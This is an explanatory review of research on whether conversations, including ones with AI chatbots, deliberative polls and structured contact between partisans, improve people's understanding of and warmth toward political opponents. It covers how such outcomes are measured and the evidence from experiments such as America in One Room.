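# Can AI assistants be designed to increase users' understanding of opposing views?

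## What does it mean to understand an opposing view, and how is it measured?

Conversational AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which learn patterns from very large amounts of text, including arguments from most sides of most public disputes. An assistant can therefore explain what people on the other side of a dispute think, or speak as if it were one of them. Experiments published in 2025 and 2026 tested whether such conversations leave people better informed about their opponents or friendlier toward them. These experiments follow decades of research on bringing opponents together in person, from moderated citizens' forums to arranged conversations between members of rival parties. Most of the evidence comes from Democrats and Republicans in the United States, so the findings may not apply in countries with more parties or less hostility between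 them.

A person understands an opposing view if they can accurately say what opponents believe and why, whether or not they agree with them or like them. *The Ideological Turing Test* (Brand, Brady and Stafford, 2025) cites a demanding version of this standard from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, in which a debater should restate the other person's position so well that the other person wishes they had put it that way. Researchers rarely apply that standard. They use easier measures, many of which capture how people feel about their opponents rather than how well they understand them.

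### Four outcomes

Understanding an opposing view is different from warmth towards the people who hold it, tolerance (accepting that they may speak, vote and hold office like anyone else) and issue attitude (a person's own position on the question). Each can change without the others. Suppose a village disagrees about a wind farm. One supporter learns that the opponents worry far more about noise at night than about the view, but he still wants the turbines and still thinks the opponents are selfish. A second supporter grows fond of an opponent who drives her to hospital appointments, though the two never discuss the turbines. A third still finds the opponents wrong and unpleasant but comes to insist that the council let them speak. A fourth turns against the project when she hears that it will lower the price of her house, without having listened to a single opponent.

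Experiments also show that people's views of their opponents can change while their own positions stay the same. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) had 1,983 American adults chat with a bot that posed as a member of their own party or the other one, and that agreed or disagreed with them on an issue of their choice. People who met an agreeing opponent rated the other party about 4 points warmer on a 100-point scale than people who met an agreeing ally. They also placed the other party's members about 11 points closer to themselves on the issue. Their own positions did not change. However, a smaller perceived distance isn't necessarily more accurate, and an opponent who agrees with you may not be typical of the other party.

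Changes in people's positions can also outlast changes in their feelings toward opponents. In *The Ideological Turing Test for moderation of issue-based affective animosity*, Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2025) asked some participants to write a case for the side they opposed. The writers' own positions shifted toward that side and were still shifted at a follow-up, typically about two weeks later, but their increased warmth toward opponents had faded by then. Only 50 people did the writing task, so the pattern is suggestive.

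Tolerance is the hardest of the four to track. In *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) found that Americans who defended their own view against a chatbot judged the two sides more alike afterward, but their support for democratic norms fell relative to people who wrote an essay alone. Before the task, 44 percent of responses were at the top of the democratic-norms scale and 40 percent were at the bottom of the intolerance scale. Those responses had no room to improve, so the scales could detect harm more easily than benefit.

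### Tests of what people know

In the simplest test, people guess how their opponents answered a survey. The misperception is the difference between the guess and the opponents' real answers. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) used six items about environmentally conscious buying, each on a five-point scale. Republicans averaged 3.73, but Democrats guessed 2.16, on the wrong side of the midpoint. *Correcting Misperceptions at a Glance* (2025) reports a study in which partisans used a slider from 0 to 100 to guess the other party's support for political violence and undemocratic practices. On average, they guessed too high on every question.

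Asking people to guess what their opponents believe has a major advantage: the guesses can be shown to be wrong. *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test*, a blog post on Experimental History about an experiment with 1,648 people, identifies two weaknesses. First, some respondents use the question to express dislike, so a Democrat who attributes a monstrous belief to Republicans may mean only that she can't stand them. Second, researchers choose the questions, probably favoring ones that people get badly wrong, so the size of the average error depends partly on their choice.

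Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018) point out in *Perspective Mistaking* that reducing a bias is different from gaining insight. If people exaggerate the other side's extremity on every question in a survey, anything that makes them guess more moderately will improve their scores, even if they have learned nothing about the other side's particular beliefs. A better survey mixes questions on which the two sides differ with questions on which they don't, and checks whether people can tell which is which. Even then, estimating the other side's views correctly doesn't show that someone understands the reasons for them.

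Cappella, Price and Nir (2002), in *Argument Repertoire as a Reliable and Valid Measure of Opinion Quality*, use a measure called argument repertoire, which counts the relevant reasons a person can give for their own opinion and the relevant reasons they think others might have for the opposite one. According to the Deliberative Democracy Institute Wiki's *Argument repertoire*, a reason is relevant if people recognise it as plausible in public debate, and scorers don't separate accurate reasons from inaccurate ones. For example, someone who said that people favour the Republicans because the party puts the poor before the rich would get a point. Scores also rise with education, political knowledge and attention to the news, so a high count may reflect practice at talking about politics more than careful listening. Only the count of opponents' reasons matters for studying opposing views, and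 a total that includes reasons for one's own side can hide it.

A person passes the Ideological Turing Test if they can argue for a view they reject and have its real supporters take them for one of their own. The economist Bryan Caplan proposed the test under that name in 2011, after Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a human. A post on the economics site Econlib describes an earlier study, from 1972, in which Dawes, Singer and Lemons had student "hawks" and "doves" on the Vietnam War write statements that typical members of each camp would endorse. Both camps rejected more of the statements their opponents had written for them than of those their own members had written.

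Brand and colleagues turned the idea into a scored measure and applied it to three disputes in Britain: Brexit, Covid-19 vaccines and veganism. Six hundred people each gave three reasons for their own side and three that someone on the other side might give. Another 1,200 people rated the reasons on a seven-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", without knowing who had written them. Under an absolute criterion, a reason written by an opponent of a position passed if a supporter of that position chose "agree" or "strongly agree". Under a relative criterion, its rating had to match the average that supporters gave to reasons from their own side, rounded to the nearest point on the scale.

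Pass rates depend strongly on the criterion. Vegans imitating meat-eaters passed 32 percent of the time on the absolute criterion and 71 percent on the relative one, because non-vegans were unenthusiastic even about each other's arguments. On the relative criterion, pass rates ranged from 54 percent for vaccines to 71 percent for veganism. Before anyone rated the reasons, however, the researchers removed sarcasm and insults and put every reason into the first person. This makes the test of content fair, but it also removes the contempt that would have exposed some writers as imitators in real life.

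Experimental History's version asked 902 American partisans to write at least 100 words on why they were a Democrat or a Republican, with half randomly assigned to lie about their party. Another 746 partisans then tried to identify the fake statements and did no better than chance. The most likely reason surveys nonetheless find large errors is that they test different knowledge. A Democrat may be able to recite the standard Republican case against regulation and still have little idea how many Republicans like to buy green products. Writing a hundred words on familiar themes is also easy, and readers could not ask questions. A statistical model did distinguish real statements from fake ones about 70 percent of the time, so the fakes differed in ways that readers missed.

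Using the test both before and after a conversation with an assistant poses another problem, because the first test is itself an intervention. When Gamba and colleagues used the same exercise as a treatment, it changed both attitudes and warmth.

### What people report about themselves

Cognitive empathy is the ability to work out what others think and feel. Researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire on which people rate how well statements about seeing things from another's point of view describe them. Some scales measure a general disposition and others measure empathy during the conversation just finished, and the two can give different results. Zhu and colleagues found that people who argued against their own view with a chatbot reported less empathy in the moment than those who did so in an essay written alone, yet their scores on the general scale rose slightly over the next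 two weeks.

Neither scale measures whether a person's understanding is accurate. *Are self-report cognitive empathy ratings valid proxies for cognitive empathy ability?* (2019) combined 85 studies with 14,327 participants and found that self-ratings accounted for about 1 percent of the variation in test performance, a correlation of about 0.1. Wendt et al. (2024) found a correlation of 0.05 among 700 Americans. They also found that the tests correlated at 0.85 with general cognitive ability, so the tests may largely measure intelligence. These tests measured a general ability to read other minds. The same objection applies less to a test about a specific group's views on a specific issue, but it still applies.

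Some studies ask people how well they understand the other side. Their answers are weak evidence because people can be confident without being accurate. Across 25 experiments, Eyal and colleagues found that telling people to imagine themselves in another person's position did not consistently make them more accurate, though it sometimes made them more confident. In Experimental History's study, writers' predictions of how many readers they would fool were almost unrelated to how many they did fool. A fluent explanation from an assistant could plausibly make users feel they had understood an opposing view, whether or not the explanation was correct.

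Self-reports are also easily biased. Most people want to appear open-minded, and someone who has just spent ten minutes talking with a chatbot about the other party can guess what the researchers hope to hear. Zhu and colleagues tried to prevent this by describing their study as data collection for AI training. Accuracy tests are less prone to this bias because wanting to please the researchers does little to help participants who don't know the answer.

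### The feeling thermometer

Most studies in this field report how warmly people feel toward a group. People rate the group on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Affective polarization is the rating of one's own side minus the rating of the other, so someone who gives 80 to her own party and 25 to its rival scores 55. *The Online Educational Program 'Perspectives' Improves Affective Polarization* (Welker, Duong et al., 2023) used this measure for progressives and conservatives.

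Affective polarization is scored as the difference between people's ratings of their own party and the other party, so it can fall because they cool toward their own. Kim and colleagues found that talking with a bot from one's own party that disagreed lowered affective polarization by about 3 points compared with talking with one that agreed, mostly because participants rated their own party less warmly. Studies should therefore report both ratings. It also matters whom participants are asked to rate. Gamba and colleagues asked about a person who disagrees on one particular policy rather than a whole party. Many partisans also rate the other party close to zero. In one follow-up by Lira Luttges and colleagues, so many ratings were near the bottom of the scale that comparing averages became unreliable, so they compared ranks instead.

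### A worked example

In an invented example, opponents' true average on a five-point item is 3.7. Before a conversation with an assistant, a participant guesses 2.3, an error of 1.4 points. Afterwards she guesses 2.9, an error of 0.8, so her misperception has fallen by 0.6 points, or 43 percent. Her issue attitude, measured by her own answer to the item, stays at 4.5, while her thermometer rating of the other party rises from 30 to 35. A researcher who recorded only her attitude would find no change, and neither that measure nor the thermometer would show that she had learned anything about her opponents' views.

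To compare results from different scales, researchers convert them into an effect size called d. This is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation of the outcome (a measure of how widely individual scores spread). If people who talked with the assistant are 5 points warmer on average than people who did not, and the standard deviation is 20, then d = 5 / 20 = 0.25. If the scores are bell-shaped, the average person in the first group would score higher than about 60 percent of the second group. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

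Some before-and-after studies instead divide the average change by the standard deviation of individual changes, which is often smaller and so gives a larger effect size. In one such study, Lira Luttges and colleagues report a 4.3-point rise in warmth as d = 0.37. Participants' starting ratings had standard deviations of about 23 and 24 in the two parties, and dividing by those would give roughly 0.18.

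### What an experiment adds

A change from before to after does not show that the conversation caused it. People may guess better the second time because the first attempt made them think, or the news may have changed in between. An experiment deals with this by randomly assigning people to either have the conversation or join a control group. The two groups are then alike on average in everything else, so the difference between them afterwards estimates the conversation's effect. Larger groups make it possible to reliably detect smaller effects. Welker and colleagues had before-and-after data from a pool of 35,209 users of their online course, but only about 54 percent gave usable answers at the end, and there was no control group. Their two randomized trials, with 341 and 775 people, are better evidence of the course's effect.

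The control group's task also matters. In one experiment, Lira Luttges and colleagues had some people debate cats and dogs with a chatbot and others play a video game. Neither group warmed to the other party as much as people who talked with a bot posing as a Republican, so chatting with a machine was probably not enough by itself to cause the warming. Their evidence that guesses became more accurate comes from a different study, in which everyone had the political conversation, so they advise more caution about that finding.

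A follow-up survey repeats the same questions days or weeks later. It is informative only if enough people return and those who drop out are similar across the groups. Kim and colleagues waited at least four weeks and presented the second survey as an unrelated study, which gave participants less reason to repeat their earlier answers just to be consistent. Eighty-two percent returned, and there was no sign that dropout rates differed between versions of the conversation.

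## What do deliberative polls change?

A deliberative poll is a survey that people take twice, with several days of reading and discussion in between. James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford University, developed it in 1988, according to Participedia, an online catalogue of experiments in public participation. He wanted to know what the public would think about an issue if people had the time and information to consider it properly. Although helping opponents understand one another was not the main purpose, the method surveys ordinary partisans before and after they spend days talking to each other, so its results are a useful benchmark for what a short conversation with an assistant might achieve.

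### The method

The organizers first draw a random sample, balanced to match the population on traits such as age, education and party. Participants answer a survey before seeing any of the project's material. Meanwhile, a committee whose members disagree checks a briefing booklet with arguments for and against each proposal. The organizers then bring the sample together, usually for a long weekend, and randomly assign people to small groups. A trained moderator takes each group through the booklet's arguments and asks members to add their own, without hinting at a personal view. Each group also agrees on questions for a panel of experts with competing views.

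At the end, everyone answers the original survey again in private. Participants don't vote or try to reach consensus, so they feel less pressure to go along with the group. When possible, the organizers recruit a control group, whose members answer both surveys but don't join the discussions.

### America in One Room

In September 2019, 526 registered voters from around the United States gathered in Dallas for America in One Room. In *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) compared the 523 who finished with a control group of 844. Participants discussed immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. They stayed in the same groups of about 13 all weekend, alternating between group discussions and sessions with experts, each 90 minutes long. Fishkin and Diamond wrote in the New York Times that the event's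 handbook was 55 pages long and that presidential candidates from both parties also took questions.

Participants rated 47 proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favor). The researchers concentrated on the 26 that divided the parties most. On each of these, at least 15 percent of Democrats were at one end of the scale, at least 15 percent of Republicans were at the other, and a majority of each party leaned the same way as its most extreme members. After the weekend, the party averages were closer on 22 of the 26. The change was statistically significant against the control group on 20, counting one proposal on which both parties ended up on the same side. The parties moved significantly closer on only five of the 21 less divisive proposals.

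The table shows the six divisive proposals on which either party's average moved furthest, followed by one on which the gap grew slightly.

| Proposal | Republicans, before → after | Democrats, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Government bond for every newborn | 2.7 → 1.4 | 6.8 → 3.5 |
| Make undocumented immigrants go home before applying to return | 7.9 → 5.3 | 3.3 → 2.4 |
| Admit fewer refugees | 7.1 → 4.7 | 3.3 → 2.4 |
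| Cut the corporate tax rate to 15% | 5.8 → 3.5 | 2.5 → 1.6 |
| $15 federal minimum wage | 3.3 → 2.6 | 8.3 → 6.3 |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | 4.2 → 6.2 | 7.2 → 8.6 |
| Green New Deal | 3.5 → 3.0 | 8.1 → 7.9 |

In every row, both parties moved in the same direction. The gaps in the first six rows closed because one party moved further than the other. For example, Republicans came to share more of the Democrats' view of refugees, while Democrats became surer of it. The two groups seem to have reached similar verdicts after hearing the same case, rather than compromised. Something in the setting could also have pushed everyone the same way. But more than 90 percent of participants strongly disagreed that their moderator had tried to influence the group, and the shifts did not all favor one party. On average, opinion moved left in four of the five areas and right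 on the economy, where Democrats worried about the cost of their own party's plans.

Participants also felt much warmer toward the opposing party. On the feeling thermometer, Democrats' average rating of Republicans rose from 19 to 33, and Republicans' rating of Democrats rose from 20 to 35, though both ratings were still cold. The control group's ratings hardly changed. Affective polarization fell by about 11 points among Democrats and 16 among Republicans, almost entirely because people felt warmer toward their opponents. Ratings of their own party moved by less than 3 points.

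The most striking figures concern people with the most extreme opinions. PolicyEd's *Can Deliberative Discussions Heal Political Divides?* (2022) reports that the Republicans with the strongest policy views raised their average rating of Democrats from 5 to 29. That average comes from ten people. Anyone who starts at 5 also has far more room to rise than to fall, and the paper gives no figures for similar people in the control group.

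### What participants learned about each other

The event produced much better evidence about opinions than about understanding. The Center for Deliberative Democracy's *America in One Room* summary reports that participants' scores on seven factual questions rose from 46 to 60 percent correct, while the control group gained 1 point. But the questions covered facts such as the number of undocumented immigrants and the tax rate on capital gains, which a person could learn without understanding why anyone would vote for the other party.

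Two other results bear more directly on understanding opposing views. According to the same summary, 95 percent of participants agreed that they had "learned a lot about people very different from me." This is a self-report, with the weaknesses already described, and the control group could not answer the question. Independent Arkansas' *America in One Room* reports that the share who thought people with different views had good reasons for them rose from 37 to 54 percent. This change in attitude is probably helpful, since people who assume their opponents have no reasons are unlikely to ask for them, but it doesn't show that participants could name those reasons.

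Neither the 2021 paper nor its follow-up reports a test in which participants guessed what the other party believed or listed its arguments. The organizers expected opinions to move because partisans had never seriously considered the other side's case. Asking participants to list that side's arguments before and after deliberating would have been an easy and direct test of this idea.

### A year later

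The researchers surveyed both groups again in July 2020, in October 2020 and after the presidential election that November. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) combines each person's answers on the 26 divisive proposals into a single score from liberal to conservative. By July, ten months after the event, participants had moved much of the way back to where they started, and the remaining change appeared to disappear when compared with the control group. Warmth toward the other party faded similarly. A Stanford summary, CDDRL's *The Lasting Effects of Deliberation on Civic Engagement*, describes the small remaining policy shifts as significant against the control group, but the paper is the better authority.

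Civic engagement lasted longer. Participants were more likely than the control group to follow the campaign closely and to believe that their political opinions were worth listening to. They were also more likely to know which party controlled each house of Congress. They had shown no gain on that question at the end of the weekend, so they had apparently kept learning after they went home. In October, 91 percent said they would vote for one of the two main candidates, compared with 86 percent of the control group.

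Participants also planned to vote differently from the control group, although the event was not meant to persuade anyone. Joe Biden led Donald Trump by 28 points among participants and by 4 points in the control group. The researchers attribute part of this difference to the leftward shift in policy views over the weekend, but they estimate that the shift raised the probability of voting for Biden by only about 2 percentage points, which would widen his lead by roughly 4. Most of the 24-point difference remains unexplained.

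Later events in the series give mixed evidence on how long changes in opinion last. About 500 people took part in an online event on election rules, and the organizers surveyed them again three months later. The Deliberative Democracy Lab's *America in One Room* follow-up reports that support for restoring the vote to people released from prison rose from 50 to 65 percent and then fell to 58. Opposition to letting party representatives challenge voters at the polls rose from 49 to 72 percent and then fell to 59. About half the gain remained in both cases, but the follow-up lists only policy changes that were still significant at three months, so the average share retained across the whole survey may be lower. As in Dallas, gains in confidence faded less than changes in opinion. The share of people who thought their own political opinions worth hearing rose from 65 to 75 percent and was still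 74 percent three months later.

In 2021, 962 people discussed climate and energy online in 104 small groups with an automated moderator. *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* (2025), by the same research team, reports that participants changed their views significantly on 66 of 72 questions, almost always toward doing more about climate change. A year later, participants who considered climate important were more likely to want Democrats to control Congress, while in the control group the two were barely related. The discussion seems to have had a lasting effect on how people connected climate change to their vote.

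A smaller event with 175 Pennsylvania voters measured their attitudes toward opponents more directly. The share who said they respected opposing viewpoints rose from 72 to 91 percent, according to CDDRL's *Pennsylvania Voters Bridge Deep Political Divides*. The announcement doesn't mention a control group or a later survey.

### Did deliberation cause the changes?

America in One Room had a control group but was not a clean experiment. According to Participedia's *America in One Room* (2022), a case report taken from their own account, the organizers randomly divided a national sample in two. In the half from which they drew participants, 2,741 people completed the first survey, but only 526, about 19 percent, attended the event in Dallas. The researchers therefore compared people willing to spend a long weekend discussing politics with strangers against people who only had to fill in questionnaires.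 About a quarter of the control group also dropped out before the second survey.

The organizers reply that the two groups looked alike at the start. In the follow-up paper, Fishkin and colleagues found no significant difference between them on five of seven questions about general political knowledge. Participants and controls were also about equally likely to say that people who strongly disagreed with them had good reasons or were thinking clearly. The mix of people in the two groups did not diverge as some dropped out over the following year.

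This is good evidence against the idea that participants were unusually friendly to their opponents from the outset, but it doesn't rule out that they were unusually ready to change. That possibility hardly weakens the basic claim about the results at the end of the weekend, because participants' opinions and feelings changed a lot in four days while the control group's did not, and it is hard to see what else could have caused the difference. However, people who would decline such an invitation might respond less. Selection is a bigger concern for the voting result, because a year is long enough for small differences between the groups to grow.

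Even if the weekend caused the changes, it is unclear which part of it did. Participants received information, talked in mixed groups with a moderator, had access to experts and candidates, and enjoyed the flattering attention of the national press. They also filled in the final survey just before leaving, when goodwill was presumably at its peak. Fishkin and colleagues partly answer this by citing two earlier studies that separated these elements, in which people who received only information changed their opinions little or not at all.

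People who kept their opinions may still have learned why opponents disagree, so this finding may be less discouraging than it sounds for an assistant that explains opposing views. The studies also don't separate the effects of the other parts of a deliberative poll, so they can't show whether a discussion would work as well without a moderator, or whether it matters that the other people in the group are opponents.

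Almost all of this evidence comes from the people who invented and ran the method, and most of it is from the United States. There are some signs that the method also works in other countries. Fishkin and colleagues describe a deliberative poll in Northern Ireland after which Protestants and Catholics each saw the other community as more trustworthy and more open to reason.

### Why didn't discussion make people more extreme?

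A well-known theory predicts the opposite of what happened in Dallas. In *The Law of Group Polarization* (1999), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that discussion tends to push a group further in the direction it already leans. People who oppose a minimum wage, for instance, will probably oppose it more after talking to each other. Sunstein gives two reasons. Members of a group that leans one way mostly hear arguments for that side. They also compare themselves with those around them and adjust their views to fit in.

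*What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007) reports an experiment in Colorado that fits the theory well. People from liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs discussed three political issues with others from their own city. Liberals became more liberal and conservatives more conservative on all three issues, and the division between the cities grew. People's anonymous opinions also became more extreme, so they were not merely saying what their neighbors wanted to hear.

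The two sets of results are compatible because the groups were different. In Colorado, people talked with those who already agreed with them. In a deliberative poll, random assignment mixes the parties, the booklet supplies arguments a group might not think of, and private surveys reduce the pressure to conform. Sunstein (2000) himself accepted that Fishkin's groups do not systematically polarize, and credited the setting and the materials. *Deliberative Distortions?* (Luskin, Sood and colleagues, 2022) examined 2,601 combinations of a group and an issue from 21 deliberative polls. It found no routine drift to the extremes and, if anything, a faint tendency toward moderation. Fishkin co-wrote the paper, but the number of groups makes a lucky selection unlikely.

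Sunstein's theory is still a warning for designers of AI assistants. A user alone with a chatbot that tends to agree with them is more like the Boulder group than the Dallas group, because most of the arguments in the conversation will support what the user already thinks.

### What an assistant could copy

Balanced briefing would be the easiest part of a deliberative poll for an assistant to reproduce. An assistant can set out the arguments for and against a proposal and, unlike a booklet, answer follow-up questions. Ensuring that the briefing is actually balanced is harder. In Dallas, experts from both parties prepared the handbook and a committee of people with opposing views checked it, but an assistant writes a new briefing for every user and nobody checks most of them.

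Software can also manage turn-taking. The automated moderator in the climate discussions limited each contribution to 45 seconds and prompted people who had stayed silent. In a private conversation, an assistant could do the equivalent by giving the opposing case its share of the time. It could also imitate the panel of competing experts by arguing each side in turn. But real experts have an interest in exposing each other's weak points, and a single system arguing both sides may challenge one side less than the other.

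An AI assistant cannot supply the other citizens whom participants meet in a deliberative poll. Larry Diamond, one of the organizers, told Stanford News that conservative professionals talked with homeless people and that low-income participants met corporate executives. He said attitudes shifted as people learned how a policy would affect someone they had met. The Dallas sample included only registered voters, so no undocumented immigrants took part, but many participants talked about undocumented relatives or acquaintances. Participants also had to explain their views to people they would see again the next morning. An assistant can pass on other people's experiences but has none of its own, and a user who dislikes where the conversation is going can simply end it.

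## Does structured contact between opponents help?

Deliberative polls combine conversation with briefings, experts and moderators, so their results don't isolate the effect of talking to an opponent. Studies of structured contact come closer to isolating it. Researchers arrange for members of opposed groups to meet or talk, sometimes for only ten minutes and with nobody guiding them. These conversations usually make people feel warmer toward their opponents. It is much less clear whether they also help people understand their opponents, because few of the experiments tested this.

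### The contact hypothesis

In *The Nature of Prejudice* (1954), the psychologist Gordon Allport argued that contact between groups can reduce prejudice, but not always. For example, a landowner who sees his servants every day may only grow surer that they belong beneath him. *The contact hypothesis re-evaluated* (Paluck, Green and Green, 2019) lists the four conditions that Allport thought would make contact work: the groups have equal status in the situation, they share a goal, they cooperate, and authorities, law or custom support the contact. Neighbors from different parties who repair a playground together with the council's support would meet all four conditions, while strangers arguing about politics online would probably meet at most one.

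The best-known evidence for contact is *A meta-analytic test of intergroup contact theory* (Pettigrew and Tropp, 2006), which pooled the results of 515 studies of many kinds of prejudice, with about 250,000 participants in 38 countries. In 94 percent of the studies, more contact was associated with less prejudice. The average correlation was −0.21, so contact accounted for about 4 percent of the variation in prejudice. The relationship also appeared in studies that met none of Allport's conditions, so the conditions may help but do not seem necessary.

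A correlation can't show that contact caused the difference, since less prejudiced people may seek out more contact. Pettigrew and Tropp tested for this and concluded that it did not explain their result. They also found a stronger average correlation, −0.33, in the more rigorous experiments. But only about 5 percent of the studies were experiments, and Paluck and colleagues found that just eight of those measured prejudice a day or more after the contact. In one experiment that measured it sooner, 35 students questioned a gay man about homosexuality for 90 minutes and answered a survey about their attitudes within the hour.

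Even after adding newer work, Paluck and colleagues found only 27 studies that randomly assigned contact and waited at least a day to measure the result. Thirteen of these used college students, and none tested interracial contact among people over 25. They concluded that it was still unclear whether contact works as a policy tool, and that researchers had not systematically tested Allport's conditions.

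In one of the better experiments, Christian and Muslim men in northern Nigeria took computer classes for 16 weeks, in either mixed or single-religion groups. The mixed classes did not reduce prejudice. Men in them discriminated less than men in single-religion classes, but only because the single-religion classes had increased discrimination.

### Does contact work by teaching people?

Early researchers, including Allport, expected contact to work mainly by teaching people about the other group. Pettigrew and Tropp (2008), in *How does intergroup contact reduce prejudice?*, compared this explanation with two others: that contact makes people less anxious about meeting the other group, and that it helps them empathize and see things from the group's perspective.

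Each explanation has two steps. If contact reduces prejudice by increasing knowledge, people with more contact must know more about the other group, and people who know more must be less prejudiced than others with the same amount of contact. Multiplying the strengths of the two steps gives the part of the relationship between contact and prejudice that knowledge accounts for. The table applies this calculation to Pettigrew and Tropp's figures.

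| Explanation | Contact → explanation | Explanation → prejudice, at equal contact | Product | Share of total correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More knowledge | 0.22 | −0.08 | −0.02 | 6% of −0.30 |
| Less anxiety | −0.29 | 0.31 | −0.09 | 31% of −0.29 |
| More empathy | 0.35 | −0.32 | −0.11 | 30% of −0.37 |

Knowledge accounts for very little of the relationship, while anxiety and empathy each account for about 30 percent. Because less anxious people also tend to be more empathetic, these shares overlap and can't be added together. The analysis is correlational, and its figures for knowledge come from only 17 samples.

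People who had more contact with the other group knew more about it, but knowing more did little to make them less prejudiced. If the same is true of political opponents, an assistant could explain their views accurately without making users like those opponents any better.

### Short conversations between partisans

*The promise and pitfalls of cross-partisan conversations for reducing affective polarization* (Santoro and Broockman, 2022) reports experiments with short video calls between Democrats and Republicans. In the first, 478 people spent about 12 minutes telling a stranger from the other party about their perfect day. The researchers told some pairs that they belonged to different parties and did not tell the rest. Both groups had the same kind of conversation, so the comparison isolates the effect of knowing that the other person belongs to the opposing party.

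Participants who knew this rated the other party's voters 9 points warmer on the feeling thermometer (d = 0.34). They were also more likely to think those voters respected people on the participants' side. Three months later, both gains had disappeared.

A second experiment, with 338 people, added political conversations. The perfect-day chat again raised warmth (d = 0.41), but asking pairs to discuss what they liked about their own party or disliked about the other had no significant effect. People who talked about their own party's strengths also felt much less listened to (d = −0.67).

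Conversations went better when they involved criticism rather than praise. Pairs who discussed the other party's flaws talked for about 18 minutes, compared with about 14 in the other groups, and came away thinking conversations across party lines were more important. In many of the recordings, people agreed with complaints about their own party, which may have surprised partners who expected them to be loyal to it.

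These results support avoiding politics to increase warmth, but not to increase understanding. A Democrat who hears about her partner's perfect day doesn't learn why he opposes gun control. Neither experiment's reported results show whether people became better at guessing or explaining the other party's views.

Other experiments suggest that political conversations can also raise warmth. Just after Joe Biden's inauguration, Rossiter and Carlson (2022) studied conversations about a particularly tense topic, the 2020 presidential election, in *Partisan Group Threat and the Consequences of Cross-partisan Conversation*. Their 578 participants either discussed the election online with an opponent for eight minutes or wrote a short essay alone. Conversation raised warmth toward the other party by 6.2 points compared with the essay, and a gain of 4.5 points remained three days later. The researchers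 expected conversation to help Republicans less, since 85 percent of them felt like losers after the election, but found no clear difference between the parties. Conversation did not change how well people thought officials had run the election.

The two studies may seem to conflict partly because they used different comparison groups. Santoro and Broockman compared a political conversation with a friendly one, while Rossiter and Carlson compared it with writing alone. The instructions may also matter, because one study asked people to discuss an election, which leaves room for doubts and shared complaints, and the other asked them to explain what they liked about their own party, which is close to promoting it.

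In 2019, the political scientists Stecuła and Levendusky brought more than 500 people from around Philadelphia together in libraries, schools and community centers. Participants read a short article about common ground between the parties, took turns saying whether they agreed with it, and then talked about politics, for about 15 minutes in all. *Talking across the political aisle isn’t a cure-all* reports that hostility toward the other party fell by almost 20 percent and that the researchers still found an effect a week later.

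However, as Santoro and Broockman point out, the comparison groups read a nonpolitical article, so it is unclear how much of the change came from talking to opponents and how much from reading that the two sides agree on more than people think. An assistant could easily provide an article about common ground, but not an opponent to talk to. Stecuła and Levendusky say that conversation helps people understand the other side's point of view, but they give a figure only for the fall in hostility.

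In *Reducing political polarization in the United States with a mobile chat platform*, Combs, Tierney and colleagues (2023) tested conversations closer to ordinary life online. They built an app on which Democrats and Republicans exchanged anonymous messages about immigration or gun control over a week. A comparison group wrote essays on the same topics. Several days after the chats, everyone took what looked like an unrelated health survey.

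People who exchanged at least ten messages with an opponent became less polarized by 0.22 standard deviations on a scale that combined feelings about the parties with positions on the issue. When the two parts were analyzed separately, only the change in positions was statistically significant. The effect was clearer when the app showed a party label for the partner, even one that falsely placed the partner in the participant's own party, but the groups were too small to compare labels reliably.

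People whose partners wrote more politely tended to become less polarized, but the researchers did not assign politeness at random, so it may not have caused the change. Adopting a more moderate position also does not show that someone understands the opposing view better.

### Why did the effect last in some studies?

Santoro and Broockman's results suggest that the warmth from a short conversation disappears within three months. In *Talking Across the Aisle*, by Braghieri, Schwardmann and Tripodi (2026), Democrats and Republicans talked by video about facts relevant to policy. The study found a reduction in affective polarization that was still present after three months, in a follow-up survey whose connection to the experiment was hidden.

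The studies differed in at least three ways that could explain this:

- **The comparison group.** Santoro and Broockman compared two groups who both talked to opponents, only one of which knew it. Braghieri and colleagues compared talking to an opponent with talking to someone from one's own party. If talking to an ally makes people more hostile to the other side, part of the difference could come from that, much as the single-religion classes did harm in Nigeria.
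- **The outcome.** Santoro and Broockman tracked warmth toward the other party, whereas affective polarization can also stay lower because people have cooled toward their own.
- **The topic.** Santoro and Broockman expected the effects of casual conversation to fade partly because it gives people little new information to think through. A discussion of policy facts demands more thought, so people may remember it for longer.

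An experiment in Brazil makes it less likely that increased hostility in the comparison group explains the results. In *Breaking the Bubble*, Blattner and Rasocha (2025) paid people on the political left and right to discuss policy with an opponent by video for at least 30 minutes, without a moderator. The comparison group watched a short video about cooking or travel, so its members could not have become more hostile by talking to allies.

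Immediately afterward, the gap between people's ratings of their own side and the other side was about a quarter smaller than in the comparison group. This effect shrank a lot over the following weeks, then held steady and was still significant after three months. The share of participants who chose to give real money to a well-off household on their own side rather than a poor one on the other side fell from 11 to 4 percent, and this effect faded less.

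Conversation length is another possible reason for the difference. More than 40 percent of the Brazilian participants talked for over an hour, while conversations in Santoro and Broockman's first experiment lasted about 12 minutes. Some studies of door-to-door canvassing have found that short conversations can have lasting effects when one person has training. None of these experiments varied length and topic separately, so it is too early to say which matters more.

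### Learning from someone you don't trust

The study by Braghieri and colleagues is also one of the few to test whether people learned anything. Participants had more to learn from opponents than from allies, because opponents knew different things, but they learned less from opponents. Recordings showed that the two kinds of conversation were very similar in content and tone, but people put less trust in what their opponents knew. In *Reducing Polarisation and Building Understanding*, Tripodi, one of the researchers, describes the difference in learning as slight. Even so, the conversations made people feel better about their opponents without making them better at learning from them.

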